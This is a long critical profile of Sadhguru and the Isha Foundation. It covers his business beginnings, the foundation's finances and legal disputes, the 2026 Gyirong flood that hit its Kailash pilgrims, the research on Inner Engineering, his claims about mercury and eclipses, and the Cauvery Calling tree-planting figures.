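# Sadhguru (Jaggi Vasudev): his career, the Isha Foundation, his campaigns and his talks on artificial intelligence

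## From business in Mysore to the Isha Foundation

Jagadish "Jaggi" Vasudev (born 3 September 1957), known by the honorific Sadhguru, is an Indian yoga teacher and the founder of the Isha Foundation, a nonprofit spiritual organisation near Coimbatore in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. He has taught since the early 1980s and has written more than thirty books, several of them New York Times bestsellers. He has also campaigned on trees, rivers and farm soil, and now regularly speaks about artificial intelligence.

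Few yoga teachers get a hearing on such questions. Sadhguru does partly because prominent institutions keep inviting him. He has addressed the United Nations' Millennium World Peace Summit, the House of Lords and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he spoke at the World Economic Forum in 2007, 2017 and 2020. The Indian Express ranked him 92nd among the hundred most powerful Indians in 2012, India Today put him 40th of fifty in 2019, and the Indian government gave him the Padma Vibhushan, its second-highest civilian award, in 2017. Rankings and invitations measure reputation, and a reputation for teaching meditation does not make him an authority on soil chemistry. Unlike most invited speakers, he also has his own organisation, with land, schools, an income and a great deal of unpaid labour. The account of how he came to build it comes mostly from him.

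### Mysore and Chamundi Hill

Vasudev grew up in Mysore, in what is now Karnataka. He left school with no wish to study further but changed his mind a year later and took a degree in English literature at the University of Mysore, finishing with second rank. He then turned down postgraduate study and went into business.

His first venture was a poultry farm. By his own account, he liked it because the birds needed little attention during the day, which left him time to write poetry. The farm made money, but his relatives disapproved of it, and he moved into construction with a firm called Buildaids, in partnership with a civil engineer friend. Vasudev had no engineering training and had learned what he knew about building while putting up the farm.

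On 23 September 1982, aged 25, Vasudev went up Chamundi Hill, outside Mysore, and sat down on a rock. By his account, he could then no longer tell himself apart from the rock or the air around him, and felt that "everything had become me." He had a similar experience at home about six days later. About six weeks later he left his businesses, and after about a year of travel and meditation he decided to teach.

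Nearly all of this comes from Vasudev, directly or through other writers. The account of the businesses rests largely on Shaili Chopra's *When I Was 25* (2014), in which well-known Indians look back on their youth. Much of the Chamundi Hill story rests on *Midnights with the Mystic* (2010) by Cheryl Simone, an admirer, and Arundhathi Subramaniam's biography *Sadhguru: More Than a Life* (2010) is also sympathetic. This hardly matters for the degree, the farm and the building firm, which are all plausible and would have left records, but an experience on a hill leaves none. One can readily believe that something happened to him there (people in many traditions describe a similar loss of the sense of self) and still doubt that it gave him knowledge other people lack. This doubt is serious because his authority as a teacher depends on the claim that it did.

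Some sources say he began teaching in 1982, while others put his first class in Mysore in 1983. The later date fits his own chronology better, because he places six weeks and then roughly a year between September 1982 and the start of his teaching, which leads to the end of 1983. The earlier date may refer to his experience on the hill. He called what he taught Sahaja Sthiti Yoga, and for some years he rode a motorcycle around Karnataka and to Hyderabad to give classes. According to Simone, he lived on the rent from the poultry farm and gave away what his students paid him, so he had evidently closed the business and kept the property.

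### The foundation and its income

He established the Isha Foundation in 1992 and began looking for a permanent site the next year. In 1994 he bought land at the foot of the Velliangiri mountains, about 40 kilometres from Coimbatore and next to the Nilgiri Biosphere Reserve, and opened the Isha Yoga Center there as the foundation's ashram, a residential spiritual centre. The events that follow involved other institutions, so the account of them does not depend on his memory alone. India's national hockey team took one of the foundation's courses in 1996. The foundation began offering courses in the United States in 1997 and classes for prisoners serving life terms in Tamil Nadu in 1998.

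Sadhguru has headed the foundation throughout. Its yoga combines postures, breathing, chanting and meditation, and it belongs to no lineage. Indian yoga teachers commonly claim authority from a line of earlier teachers, but Isha's practitioners trace their yoga to Sadhguru's personal insight, so the tradition has no senior figure who could correct him.

The foundation describes itself as almost entirely run by volunteers. This keeps its wage bill down, and supporters see so many people working unpaid as a sign of what the practice has done for them, which may be true. Relying on volunteers also means that most people who know the organisation from the inside are devoted to Sadhguru, so their accounts are more reliable on their own experience than on how well he runs it.

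The foundation's income comes from donations, course fees, pilgrimages and sales of goods such as yoga mats and toiletries. A leadership course for business people has cost $6,500 a head. In 2021 a place on the annual pilgrimage to Mount Kailash in Tibet cost up to 5 million rupees, more than $50,000, with cheaper places offering less time with Sadhguru. The American branch alone reported revenue of $40 million in 2022. That figure excludes the Indian parent's income and does not show how the money was spent. The American branch has a centre of some 17,000 acres near McMinnville, Tennessee. Ross Simonini reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2024 that Sadhguru meant to turn the site into a community of 20,000 to 30,000 people.

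The foundation also spends money on several welfare programmes. The Isha Vidhya schools offer rural children computer-aided teaching in English, partly funded by outside donors. In 2010, for example, the charitable arm of India's state life insurer funded construction at a school in Coimbatore. A rural health programme dating from 2003 was operating in 4,200 villages by 2010. The villages had a combined population of seven million, not all of whom were necessarily patients. An affiliate, Isha Outreach, has had an agreement with the state of Bihar since 2025 to develop and run crematoria, and five were operating by 2026.

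### Disputes over the centre

The ashram lies between a mountain range and a biosphere reserve, and its location has led to disputes for most of its existence. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, reported that between 1994 and 2008 the foundation built about 32,856 square feet of buildings in a protected area with approval only from the local town council. The news site Newslaundry later alleged that buildings there also lacked permission from the state's hill-area conservation authority. In 2017 opponents complained to the National Green Tribunal, a specialised environmental court, arguing that the construction had harmed an elephant corridor, and tribal residents, Dalit groups and left-wing organisations protested. The foundation maintains that it built on private land outside any such corridor.

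The most important ruling depended on whether the centre counted as an educational institution. In November 2021 Tamil Nadu's pollution control board issued a notice saying the foundation had built between 2006 and 2014 without the environmental clearance that large projects need before work starts. The foundation replied that it was an educational institution and that a 2014 amendment to the national rules exempted such institutions. The Madras High Court agreed in December 2022 and quashed the notice. The board appealed very late, and on 28 February 2025 the Supreme Court left the High Court's decision in place, adding that any future expansion would need prior permission and that other builders could not use the case as a precedent. The foundation therefore keeps the buildings covered by the notice, but it won because it was classed as an educational institution, and neither court found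 that the construction had done the forest no harm.

In 2024 the Supreme Court considered a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to establish whether someone is being held unlawfully. A father had alleged that the foundation was confining his two adult daughters at the ashram, and the Madras High Court had ordered the police to make inquiries there. At the foundation's request, the Supreme Court stayed that order and took over the petition. The women, aged 42 and 39, told the judges that they lived at the ashram by choice, and the court closed the case on 18 October 2024. It held that the petition had served its purpose and that it was "unnecessary for this court to expand the ambit" of the proceedings. A couple's similar complaint about their two adult daughters had also been dismissed in 2016. The courts have answered the charge of confinement about as clearly as they can, since adults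 may join an ashram against their parents' wishes. The Supreme Court deliberately did not address the wider police inquiry that the High Court had wanted.

More recent allegations concern the foundation's schools. In April 2025 The News Minute, an Indian news site, reported that a couple in the United States had accused a teacher at the Isha Home School in Coimbatore of sexually assaulting their daughter between 2007 and 2010, and that she had complained to the police. The same year, police registered a case under India's child-protection law against four staff members and a former student over alleged assault at a school the foundation runs and officials' alleged failure to act on complaints. The foundation disputes the accounts and calls them "coordinated, vested, and failed attacks". It has also sued the Tamil magazine Nakkheeran. In March 2026 the Delhi High Court temporarily barred the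 magazine from publishing defamatory material about the foundation and ordered it to take down videos and articles, and in August the court extended the order to dozens more videos. Such an injunction holds until the trial and does not settle whether what the magazine published was true.

### The flood at Gyirong

Mount Kailash is sacred to Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and pilgrims walk about 33 miles around its base at high altitude. The foundation has long taken large parties there, including 514 people in 2010, and in 2026 it organised 21 groups. On the morning of 26 August, one returning group was at the immigration building at Gyirong Port, on the Chinese side of the border with Nepal, when a flood of ice, rock and mud destroyed the building.

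Chinese officials gave the cause four days later. According to Global Times' *Glacier collapse in Nepal triggers mudslide in China's Xizang* (2026), a glacier on the Nepali mountain Langtang Lirung broke at about 5,200 metres at around 10:52 on the morning of the disaster. The ice fell more than a kilometre, scoured the slope and became a debris flow, which ran about 22 kilometres down to the port and flattened 27 buildings. The damage was greater in Nepal, where the death toll passed 1,000 early in September and about 900 workers were missing from hydropower projects, according to PBS's *Nepal's death toll from glacier collapse and flood exceeds 1000*.

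The foundation lost contact with 77 pilgrims and three volunteers. According to the foundation's timing in South First's *No sirens, no alerts* (2026), the group's leader, Praveen, sent word at 9:05 that they had arrived, and the flood struck at about 9:14. Maa Gambhiri, who coordinates the pilgrimages, said that the weather was clear, that nobody had issued a warning, and that the group may have had 20 or 30 seconds to react. If the foundation was using Nepali time, which is two and a quarter hours behind China's, the glacier broke at about 8:37 and the flood took about 37 minutes to arrive. That would have been enough time to evacuate the building if anyone upstream had been able to raise an alarm.

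Sadhguru was in Tibet, at the foundation's camp at Saga, and broke down as he told his followers there what had happened (NDTV, *Sadhguru Breaks Down As 80 Of Isha Group Missing In Nepal Flood*). He asked the Chinese authorities to let him and a small team of volunteers into Gyirong, as The News Minute's *80 Isha pilgrims missing in Tibet flash flood* (2026) reported the next day. On 29 August the foundation's people were still about 25 kilometres from the site, the closest they could get. In a letter to families that day, the Isha Foundation (2026) wrote that debris probably lay 45 to 50 feet deep at the port and that local experts thought survival very unlikely. It added that everything its teams had seen "has led us to expect the worst".

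The next day, at a gathering in Kathmandu, Sadhguru went further and urged his followers to accept that the pilgrims had died. He said they had been in the building at that hour because Isha groups tried to be first at the crossing, where latecomers could wait for hours. He called this a "silly discipline". Sadhguru had been pleased when Praveen reported the group's early arrival. "I only wish we didn't have so much discipline," he said (NPR, *Hindu pilgrims, on arduous trek, among Nepal's missing*, 2026).

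It would be easy to take that as an admission of fault, but I doubt it will bear the weight.

The early start explains why this group was in the building at 9:14, but hundreds of other people were also at the port. If Maa Gambhiri is right about the weather and the lack of warnings, the leaders had no reason to hold the group back. She speaks for the organiser, so her account needs outside support. Chinese officials gave it a little support when they described the collapse as part of a new pattern of hazard in the region.

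Sadhguru said the disaster had physical causes and blamed human activity. "Physical phenomena are physical phenomena ruled by physical laws," he said, and he asked people not to belittle the suffering with mystical explanations. The Chinese officials also traced the glacier's instability to long-term warming, and NPR cites a finding by the mountain research body ICIMOD that Himalayan glaciers now lose ice twice as fast as they did 25 years ago. Sadhguru proposed a Himalayan Board on which India, China, Pakistan, Nepal and Bhutan would at least consult one another about the range, and pledged 10 million rupees to Nepal's relief fund, according to Prokerala's *Sadhguru calls for 5-nation Himalayan Board to tackle disasters*. He also announced a death ritual for the victims at the Isha Yoga Center.

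He defended the pilgrimage as important to Hindu culture and to Nepal's economy. Hindol Sengupta, a historian of religion, told NPR that roads and cars now bring tens of thousands more people to the Himalayan shrines than the old treks did, and that this is harming the ecology. Sengupta did not blame tourism for the collapse, but the foundation had around 1,400 people at various stages of the journey that season, so it contributed to the traffic that worries him.

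Establishing who died has been slow. By 5 September the Chinese authorities had confirmed 43 deaths at the port and listed 519 people as missing, 261 of them foreigners, according to People's Daily's *43 dead, 519 missing after mudslide hits border port in China's Xizang* (2026). Xinhua's *261 foreign nationals unaccounted for after mudslide hits border port* (2026) gives a breakdown by country that does not match the foundation's list. The foundation counted 22 people from the United States, 12 from Canada and 11 from Australia in its group alone, while the Chinese figures for everyone missing at the port were 18, six and six. Across all nationalities, at least 22 of the foundation's 80 were either missing from the Chinese count or listed under another nationality. The three volunteers on the Nepali side could account for only a few of those 22.

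On 7 September the Chinese command centre announced that it had confirmed the identities of some victims and had set up a team of experts to identify the rest, according to People's Daily's *Some victims identified after mudslide hits border port in China's Xizang* (2026). Recovery teams were taking fingerprints, noting tattoos and collecting belongings, 993 items in all. But Chan and Wang reported for Reuters that families and diplomats were frustrated at how little China would tell them. Representatives of four governments said that Beijing had not explained how it would handle DNA identification, and diplomats could not learn whether families might see video from the crossing. In Nepal, forensic teams from five countries, including China, had joined the police in DNA work by 10 September, according to the *Daily Situation Update on Bhote Koshi River Floods* (2026) from Nepal's Ministry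 of Foreign Affairs.

Two days later the foundation said that all 80 were still unaccounted for and that identification "may take considerable time", according to IANS's *77 Kailash Manasarovar pilgrims, 3 volunteers still unaccounted for after Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026). By then it had given the search teams photographs and identification details and was in touch with the embassies of all 19 countries the group came from, as Hindustan Times' *77 Kailash pilgrims, 3 volunteers missing in Nepal flash floods* (2026) also reported.

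## Inner Engineering: the teaching, the books and the evidence

Inner Engineering is the Isha Foundation's main course, and students must finish it before attending the foundation's advanced retreats. It combines a philosophy with a set of exercises. There is modest evidence for the exercises, but it supports the philosophy much less than admirers suppose.

### What a participant does

The online version dates from 2011 and takes about four weeks at the participant's own pace. *The Effect of Inner Engineering Online (IEO) Program on Reducing Stress* (Upadhyay, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes seven lessons of 90 minutes each. Sadhguru reasons from everyday experience and tells comic stories, and each lesson ends with a guided meditation and questions to write about. Participants also learn Upa Yoga, six simple exercises for the joints, muscles and breath. The home practice combines these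 exercises with some chanting of "aum" and quiet sitting, and takes about 30 minutes a day.

Trained instructors afterwards teach the course's best-known practice, the Shambhavi Mahamudra Kriya, in a live session. It is a seated routine of 21 minutes. *From strain to strength* (Swaminathan, DeSchryver and colleagues, 2025) describes it as five ways of controlling the breath in a fixed order, with chanting and muscular locks in the abdomen and pelvic floor. It ends with about five minutes of simply watching the breath. The foundation asks people to do it twice a day for 40 days and once a day after that. Participants pay a registration fee, and those in Swaminathan's study also paid it.

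The best-known retreat, Samyama, is far more demanding. Applicants must have completed Inner Engineering and three further courses, according to *Samyama Program* (2022), and they must pass an interview. For the two months beforehand they eat a vegan diet and practise for three or four hours a day. They then spend eight days in silence, meditating for more than ten hours a day. About 20,000 people have done it, according to Inverse's *Scientists unravel an intriguing link between meditation and immunity*. Anyone who completes the retreat has shown unusual stamina and faith in the method, so Samyama's graduates are a poor guide to what meditation would do for other people.

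### The central claim

Sadhguru holds that a person's well-being depends on how they manage their own body, mind and energy, not on outer circumstances. In his view, other people and events will never go entirely as a person wishes, but each person creates their own response to them. He uses the word "engineering" because he treats joy as a technical matter, in which anyone who handles the body, breath and attention correctly will become joyful, whatever they believe.

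This is partly true. The Stoics said much the same, and people in similar circumstances differ greatly in how content they are. But circumstances also affect the mind, and a teaching that tells people to look inward can excuse whoever is making them miserable. Upadhyay and colleagues tested the course on the staff of a technology company, where this is a practical concern. Their paper cites a Harvard Business Review article entitled "Employee burnout is a problem with the company, not the person".

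"Energy" is the hardest of his terms to define. In *Developing an Inclusive Consciousness* (2016), a talk at Google, Sadhguru had the audience rub their palms together, then hold them a few inches apart with their eyes closed. Most people who try this feel something between their hands. He told them that their "sensory body" had expanded beyond the skin, and he cited phantom limbs, the feeling that an amputated leg is still there, as proof that such a body exists. As is typical of his teaching, the experience is real but his explanation goes well beyond it. Rubbing warms the skin and stimulates its nerve endings, which is enough to explain the tingling, and neurologists attribute phantom limbs to the brain's continuing map of the missing part.

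### Four parts of the mind

In the same talk Sadhguru divided the mind into four parts with Sanskrit names. Buddhi is the intellect, which works by taking things apart. Ahankara is identity, a person's sense of what they belong to, and it directs the intellect. Someone who identifies with one nation or religion will therefore use even a good intellect for cruelty, he said, giving the Taliban as an example. Manas is memory, most of it unconscious and held throughout the body, such as the knowledge of how to hold a glass. Chitta is intelligence without memory. He considers it the most important of the four and says it turns an apple into a human body, which no intellect can do.

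Sadhguru uses the example of a biopsy to argue against relying on the intellect alone. A doctor can learn something true about a patient's illness by taking a biopsy and cutting it open. Nobody can get to know the patient as a person that way, and the more finely one cuts, the less of the person remains. He likens pursuing unity by argument to "using a knife to stitch", and concludes that the intellect is the right tool for the material side of life but not for life itself.

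The example works because "know" has two meanings. Knowing a friend is different from knowing facts about the friend, and no quantity of facts adds up to the acquaintance. Philosophers have often made this distinction, and it is right, but it does not show that the intellect can only divide. Darwin combined fossils, finches and pigeon breeding in a single explanation, and ecologists study forests as wholes. Sadhguru also mocks Descartes for supposing that we exist because we think, since we must exist before we can think. But Descartes was looking for something he could not doubt, not explaining what causes us to exist. He found that doubting was a kind of thinking, which required a thinker.

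Sadhguru's account of chitta has a different problem. Biochemists can describe in detail how a body breaks down an apple and builds tissue from it, and the process depends on inherited instructions in the cells. Sadhguru would count those instructions as memory, and he says that chitta uses the memory in manas, so it is unclear what is left for an intelligence without memory to do. He also uses the word unusually. In the Vedanta school of Hindu philosophy, which lists the same four parts of the mind, chitta is commonly the part that remembers. In Patanjali's *Yoga Sutras* it means the mind as a whole, which yoga is supposed to quiet. A teacher may redefine old terms, but students who take the scheme for the ancient Indian account of the mind are learning Sadhguru's version of it.

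### The books

*Inner Engineering: A Yogi's Guide to Joy* (2016) sets out the course's philosophy. It opens with Sadhguru's own story, including the experience on Chamundi Hill, and then covers body, mind and energy, with exercises for the reader. His main argument is about responsibility, which he reads literally as the ability to respond. He argues that people who blame others for their state give up control of it, and that they can change it by taking responsibility. This is sound advice for many people, but it suits problems with their own reactions, such as a bad temper, better than problems caused by someone else, such as a bad landlord.

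In *Karma: A Yogi's Guide to Crafting Your Destiny* (2021), Sadhguru argues that karma means action, not cosmic reward and punishment as is popularly believed. He says people are bound by the residue of their past actions, a store of memory that shapes their tendencies without their noticing. They can loosen its hold by acting deliberately instead of by compulsion. A secular reader could accept most of this as an account of habit. His claim that the store includes memory from earlier lives is harder to accept, because habits from a previous birth, unlike those from childhood, leave no evidence that one can check. Both books were New York Times bestsellers, which is good evidence that readers find him useful.

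In *Death: An Inside Story* (2020) he argues that dying is gradual, that life energy leaves the body in stages after the heart stops, and that preparation and ritual can help the dying and the dead. Medical evidence supports the first claim to the extent that cells and organs fail at different times, but it does not support the claim that life energy leaves in stages. The foundation acts on these beliefs, which help explain its crematoria and the ritual Sadhguru announced for the pilgrims lost at Gyirong.

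### The retreat and the 220 genes

Arguably the strongest study Isha's supporters can cite is *Large-scale genomic study reveals robust activation of the immune system*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading American journal. Chandran, Bermúdez and colleagues (2021) took blood from 106 people who attended the Samyama retreat in Tennessee in April 2018. They measured which genes were active five to eight weeks before the retreat, on its first day, just after it and three months later. After the retreat, 220 genes connected with the immune response were more active, including 68 involved in signalling by interferon, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. The activity of inflammation genes did not change significantly.

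The vegan food is unlikely to be the main cause, because participants had changed their diet weeks before the retreat and the samples showed most of the change in gene activity during the retreat itself. UF Health, the medical arm of the University of Florida, announced that the effect was due primarily to meditation, but the study cannot support this because it had no comparison group. For eight days the participants also kept silence, slept at fixed hours and lived apart from their jobs and families, and any of these might have contributed. A virus spreading among them might also have contributed, since the interferon genes that became more active are the ones that respond to infection. The absence of inflammation counts against that explanation, but a group living at the centre without meditating would have tested it properly.

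*Health Benefits of the Isha Samyama Sadhana Meditation Programme* (Giridharan and Godbole, 2026) reports that the effect had largely reversed after three months. Nobody has shown that the participants caught fewer infections or recovered faster, and the comparisons with severe COVID-19 and multiple sclerosis used other researchers' data on patients who had not meditated. Chandran guessed that 20 minutes of practice would activate the same genes, but told Inverse that "we haven't tested that yet". In an earlier study of 38 people on a three-month retreat, published as *Yoga, Meditation and Mind-Body Health*, Cahn and colleagues (2017) found, against their expectations, that several inflammatory proteins in the blood rose. They measured proteins instead of gene activity, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but together they make it hard to say simply that Isha's retreats strengthen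 immunity without inflammation.

Several of the researchers have ties to Isha. Chandran took up the 21-minute practice at his wife's urging before he studied it. For Better Science (2021), a hostile blog, pointed out that the team declared no conflict of interest, although Balachundhar Subramaniam directs the Sadhguru Center for a Conscious Planet and Senthilkumar Sadhasivam sits on its advisory board. The centre opened in 2020 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. The blog is right that readers should have been told. But it wrongly concluded that the team's work on gut bacteria had failed, since those results have now appeared. It also offers no evidence for its claim that Isha's business pays for the centre.

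### Trials of the everyday practice

Someone deciding whether to take the course needs a different kind of study, one that randomly assigns people to practise or not. Upadhyay and colleagues ran one with 71 employees of an American technology company. Half took Inner Engineering Online for four weeks, while the rest read a book of their choice for 30 minutes a day. On a stress scale from 0 to 40, the typical score fell by 3 points in the first group and 1.5 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression, burnout, mindfulness or joy.

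The researchers then looked only at the 12 of 34 employees who had practised on at least three days a week for two weeks. Their stress fell by 6.5 points, significantly more than the readers' did, and the paper's conclusion rests on this result. But selecting employees this way loses the benefit of assigning them to groups at random. People who keep up a new routine may have had quieter months or more faith in the course, and either could lower their stress. *Consciousness, cognition, and compassion*, an editorial on research in the field, reports that the course reduced stress among technology professionals, without mentioning that the result applied only to those who practised regularly.

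The authors came from the Sadhguru Center, Isha's Tennessee institute and other institutions. They deserve credit for publishing a result so unhelpful to the course.

A larger trial had better results. It assigned 679 undergraduates during the pandemic to either Upa Yoga or a waiting list. Stress fell more in the yoga group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small. Some of that difference may be due to expectation, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The trial is the largest of three randomised trials in *Effects of Isha Yoga Practices on Health Outcomes*, a review of nine controlled studies by Giridharan, Pandiyan and colleagues (2026). The other two involved hospital patients. Among 40 people with cancer, symptoms did not change significantly, and among 72 transplant recipients, an early gain on one part of a quality-of-life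 scale had disappeared by day 100. The review omits the technology-company trial, perhaps because its search terms did not include "Inner Engineering".

Swaminathan and colleagues, all at the Sadhguru Center, spent a year following people who had learned the Shambhavi Mahamudra Kriya. Typical stress scores fell from 13 to 7 within six weeks and stayed there. This is weak evidence that the practice works, because the study had no comparison group and only 41 of the 188 people enrolled completed every survey. People who found the practice useless had little reason to keep answering. A Tundra Space copy of the trial registry lists a six-month study of the same practice, with 77 people, as complete in December 2025. That study should be more informative because it was planned with a comparison group.

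The findings on ageing are the most exaggerated in publicity. In *Sleep-Based Brain Age Is Reduced in Advanced Inner Engineering Meditators*, Banks, Hariri and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain waves of 34 experienced meditators as they slept and estimated that their brains were 5.9 years younger than their real age. Asianet Newsable reported that the meditation "can reverse brain aging", but the study found no reversal. The estimate did not improve after the four-day retreat, and it had no significant link with years of practice. The researchers, several of them from the Sadhguru Center, acknowledge that people with healthier brains may be more likely to take up meditation.

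The trials make it reasonable to expect a small reduction in stress from regular practice, about as much as one would expect from other meditation courses. The biological studies suggest that intense retreats temporarily affect the body. None of this research bears on consciousness in Sadhguru's sense of something distinct from thought and emotion, because it relies on questionnaires about how people feel and tests of blood chemistry. The team behind the 2018 retreat studies did register the hypothesis that "higher consciousness and ecstasy" result from raised levels of anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes, and of a protein that supports nerve cells. Had they confirmed it, they would have given the state a chemical explanation, which would do little to support a belief in chitta.

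### Mercury and eclipses

Critics who call Sadhguru a pseudoscientist have their strongest cases where he makes a specific claim about matter that contradicts physical laws. He himself says the material world is a matter for the intellect, and after the Gyirong flood he told his followers that physical laws govern physical phenomena. Critics can therefore make their case without disputing anything about consciousness.

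Sadhguru has said repeatedly that he can make mercury solid at room temperature. Pure mercury melts at about minus 39 degrees Celsius, and no ritual or handling can change that at ordinary pressure. It does form a solid when mixed with silver or tin, as in dental fillings, but the result is an alloy. In a 2018 article for the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, the neuroscientist Sumaiya Shaikh rejected the claim and set out the evidence that mercury is toxic. Mercury vapour damages the brain and kidneys, so the error could hurt people. A laboratory could quickly determine what his solid mercury contains.

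Sadhguru also defends mercury as an ingredient in Siddha, a traditional medicine of southern India. He argues that its physicians have long known how to purify the metal and make it safe, and that a ban would destroy their tradition. This is a better argument than the one about solid mercury. Processing can turn mercury into compounds such as the sulphide, which the body absorbs much less readily, and the Minamata Convention, the international treaty restricting mercury, exempts products used in traditional practices. But the processed product still contains mercury. Whether a given remedy is safe depends on its compound, dose and contaminants, and a long tradition is a poor substitute for measuring them, because slow poisoning is easy to mistake for the disease being treated.

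Sadhguru claims that cooked food deteriorates unusually fast during a lunar eclipse and that people should not eat then. He says the moon passes through something like its whole monthly cycle in a few hours, and that the energies of the earth and the body respond as if a month had gone by. He also argues that if the moon can move the oceans through tides, it can presumably affect a body made mostly of water. The politician and writer Shashi Tharoor is among those who have criticised him for this.

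The moon's monthly phases come from the changing angle at which we see its sunlit half. In a lunar eclipse, the earth's shadow crosses a full moon, so the eclipse only looks like the monthly phases. Tides depend on gravity, which a shadow does not alter. The moon's pull during an eclipse is practically the same as at any other full moon, when Sadhguru does not object to eating. An effect on food could be tested by cooking one pot of rice on an eclipse night and another at the next full moon, keeping both at the same temperature and counting the bacteria.

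## Environmental campaigns, state honours and politics

The factual claims behind Sadhguru's environmental campaigns are much more credible than his claims about mercury and eclipses. Many Indian rivers are in poor condition, farm soil is losing organic matter, and trees can help with both problems in some places. The foundation has run four campaigns since 2004, attracting enormous attention and planting a great many saplings. There is far less evidence that the saplings survived or that any river gained water from them.

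### Project GreenHands and Rally for Rivers

Project GreenHands began in 2004, though the foundation traces its work with farmers to 1998. It aimed to restore soil and water in Tamil Nadu by raising cheap saplings and persuading farmers, schools and towns to plant them. The Indian government gave the project its environmental prize, the Indira Gandhi Paryavaran Puraskar, in 2010. VICE World News reported that the foundation cancelled a campaign the same year after activists objected to an event's sponsor, Dow Chemical. Dow owns Union Carbide, whose Bhopal plant leaked gas that killed thousands of people in 1984.

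A field coordinator later said that two decades of this work had produced 65 million saplings "that have matured into trees", according to Covai Post's *Cauvery Calling*. He also said farmers had planted 21 million saplings in the previous two years. If the 65 million includes those, about a third of the trees he called mature had been planted within the previous two years.

The Rally for Rivers campaign of September 2017 covered all of India. Sadhguru proposed a belt of trees a kilometre wide along each bank of every major river, with forest on government land and fruit trees on farms. In an interview for Down To Earth's *Is Rally for Rivers based on impractical ideas?*, he said this would require 40,000 square kilometres, about a quarter of it government land. Other owners would have to provide the remaining 30,000, an area the size of Belgium.

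Sadhguru drove across 16 states in a month and held more than 146 public events to build support, according to National Geographic (2018). People signed up by "missed call", ringing a number and hanging up before anyone answered. The foundation counts 162 million supporters. India Rivers Week (2017), a forum of river campaigners, asked what was supposed to follow the missed calls.

On 3 October Sadhguru gave Prime Minister Narendra Modi a draft policy, which official committees studied and the central government recommended to the states. Karnataka, Assam, Chhattisgarh, Punjab, Maharashtra and Gujarat signed agreements with the foundation to plant along river banks. Covai Post lists six states as carrying out the recommendations, but with Uttarakhand and Odisha in place of Assam and Gujarat. It does not report how much river bank any of them planted.

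Indian ecologists mostly objected to what the campaign left out. Sunderrajan Krishnan, quoted in Firstpost's *Rally for Rivers*, wanted to start by cleaning the water from cities, which treated only about 30 percent of their sewage. Other researchers told Down To Earth that many rivers were dying because people pumped too much groundwater, and that more trees might make this worse. In The News Minute's *Why tree planting is not the answer*, one critic called the campaign "greenwashing" because it promoted trees while keeping quiet about dams. Another, the environmental activist Nityanand Jayaraman, pointed to its sponsors, including the Adani group and the state oil company ONGC.

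The charge of greenwashing is fair against the sponsors, because a company with a poor environmental record has good reason to prefer a campaign about planting trees to one about pollution. But the charge does not show that Sadhguru was insincere or that the trees were useless. The Wire called his arguments "not incorrect" but incomplete, which seems about right.

### 2.42 billion trees

Cauvery Calling, launched in July 2019, applied the idea to one river and improved it. The Cauvery rises in Karnataka and crosses Tamil Nadu to the Bay of Bengal, and about 84 million people depend on it. The Isha Foundation's press statement *Cauvery Calling* (2026) puts the loss of flow at over 40 percent in 70 years and the loss of original tree cover at 87 percent. The organisers' remedy is for farmers to grow trees among their crops and sell the timber and fruit. The target was 2.42 billion trees in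 12 years.

Sadhguru publicised the campaign with a motorcycle tour, but much of the work since then has been ordinary agricultural advice. More than 200 field staff visit farms, test soil and water, and recommend species. The foundation sells timber saplings for five rupees and fruit saplings for ten, answers a helpline, and runs WhatsApp groups for 60,000 farmers.

The Cauvery basin covers about 83,000 square kilometres, or 8.3 million hectares, so the target of 2.42 billion trees works out to about 290 per hectare, or one every six metres in each direction. Roads, towns and reservoirs can't be planted, so if two-thirds of the basin is farmland, each hectare of farm would need about 440 trees. Farmers could fit many of them along boundaries and between rows, but the trees would shade crops and need watering while young, and farmers would earn nothing from the timber for years.

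In practice farmers seem to plant more densely than 290 trees per hectare. The Isha Foundation's annual report for 2024–25, *Cauvery Calling*, lists 122 million saplings on an estimated 85,000 hectares. That is about 1,400 per hectare, a density more typical of a timber plantation than of a field with trees in it. At that density the whole target would fit on a fifth of the basin, but the farmers there would have little room for anything else. Sadhguru's claim that farmers can add trees without giving up their existing crops is much easier to believe at the lower density.

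By June 2026 the total had reached 136 million trees and 263,306 farmers, according to the campaign's own *Cauvery Calling Newsletter* (Conscious Planet, 2026). That is 5.6 percent of the target after seven of the 12 years. Finishing on time would take more than 450 million trees a year. The foundation plans to plant 12 million in 2026–27, according to The Week's *Isha Foundation says 13.4 crore trees planted under Cauvery Calling* (2026), and at that rate the rest would take about 190 years. Farmers have planted an average of 516 trees each, so reaching the target would take about 4.7 million farmers at that average. Only 3,604 joined between April and June.

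Even 5.6 percent overstates the campaign's progress. The newsletter counts its total from the "launch of movement", but the annual report attributes the foundation's total to 27 years of work. Based on figures in Covai Post, between 44 and 65 million of the trees predate Cauvery Calling, which leaves 71 to 92 million for the campaign, or 3 to 4 percent of what it promised.

Many of these trees are also far from the Cauvery and cannot add water to it, though they may greatly help local farmers. According to district figures in the annual report, about two-fifths of the trees went to districts that drain into other rivers or straight to the sea. These include Chennai, Madurai, Kanyakumari and Tiruvannamalai, which received the most trees of any district. Karnataka, where the river rises, received about 7 percent.

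### How many survive, and who earns

A sapling count is of little use without a survival rate. Staff visit farms every year to record how many saplings have lived and why others died, according to a case study by UNCCD, the United Nations convention on desertification. The foundation should therefore be able to calculate a rate, but neither the case study nor the annual report gives one. The case study's figure of 192,000 farmers is also about a fifth below the foundation's own figure for a similar number of trees.

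The foundation has publicised a survival rate of 90 percent for one farm. Conscious Planet's *Cauvery Calling Newsletter* (2026) for January to March reports that Murugesan, a farmer in Ariyalur, planted 2,000 Melia dubia trees on two and a half acres in 2019 and earned 1.5 million rupees in five years. Melia dubia is a fast-growing plywood timber, so he presumably earned the money by felling the trees. This is a good result for Murugesan, but it complicates the environmental claims. The foundation expects its 122 million trees to absorb 49 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 30 years, and trees felled after five years will not absorb carbon for the other 25.

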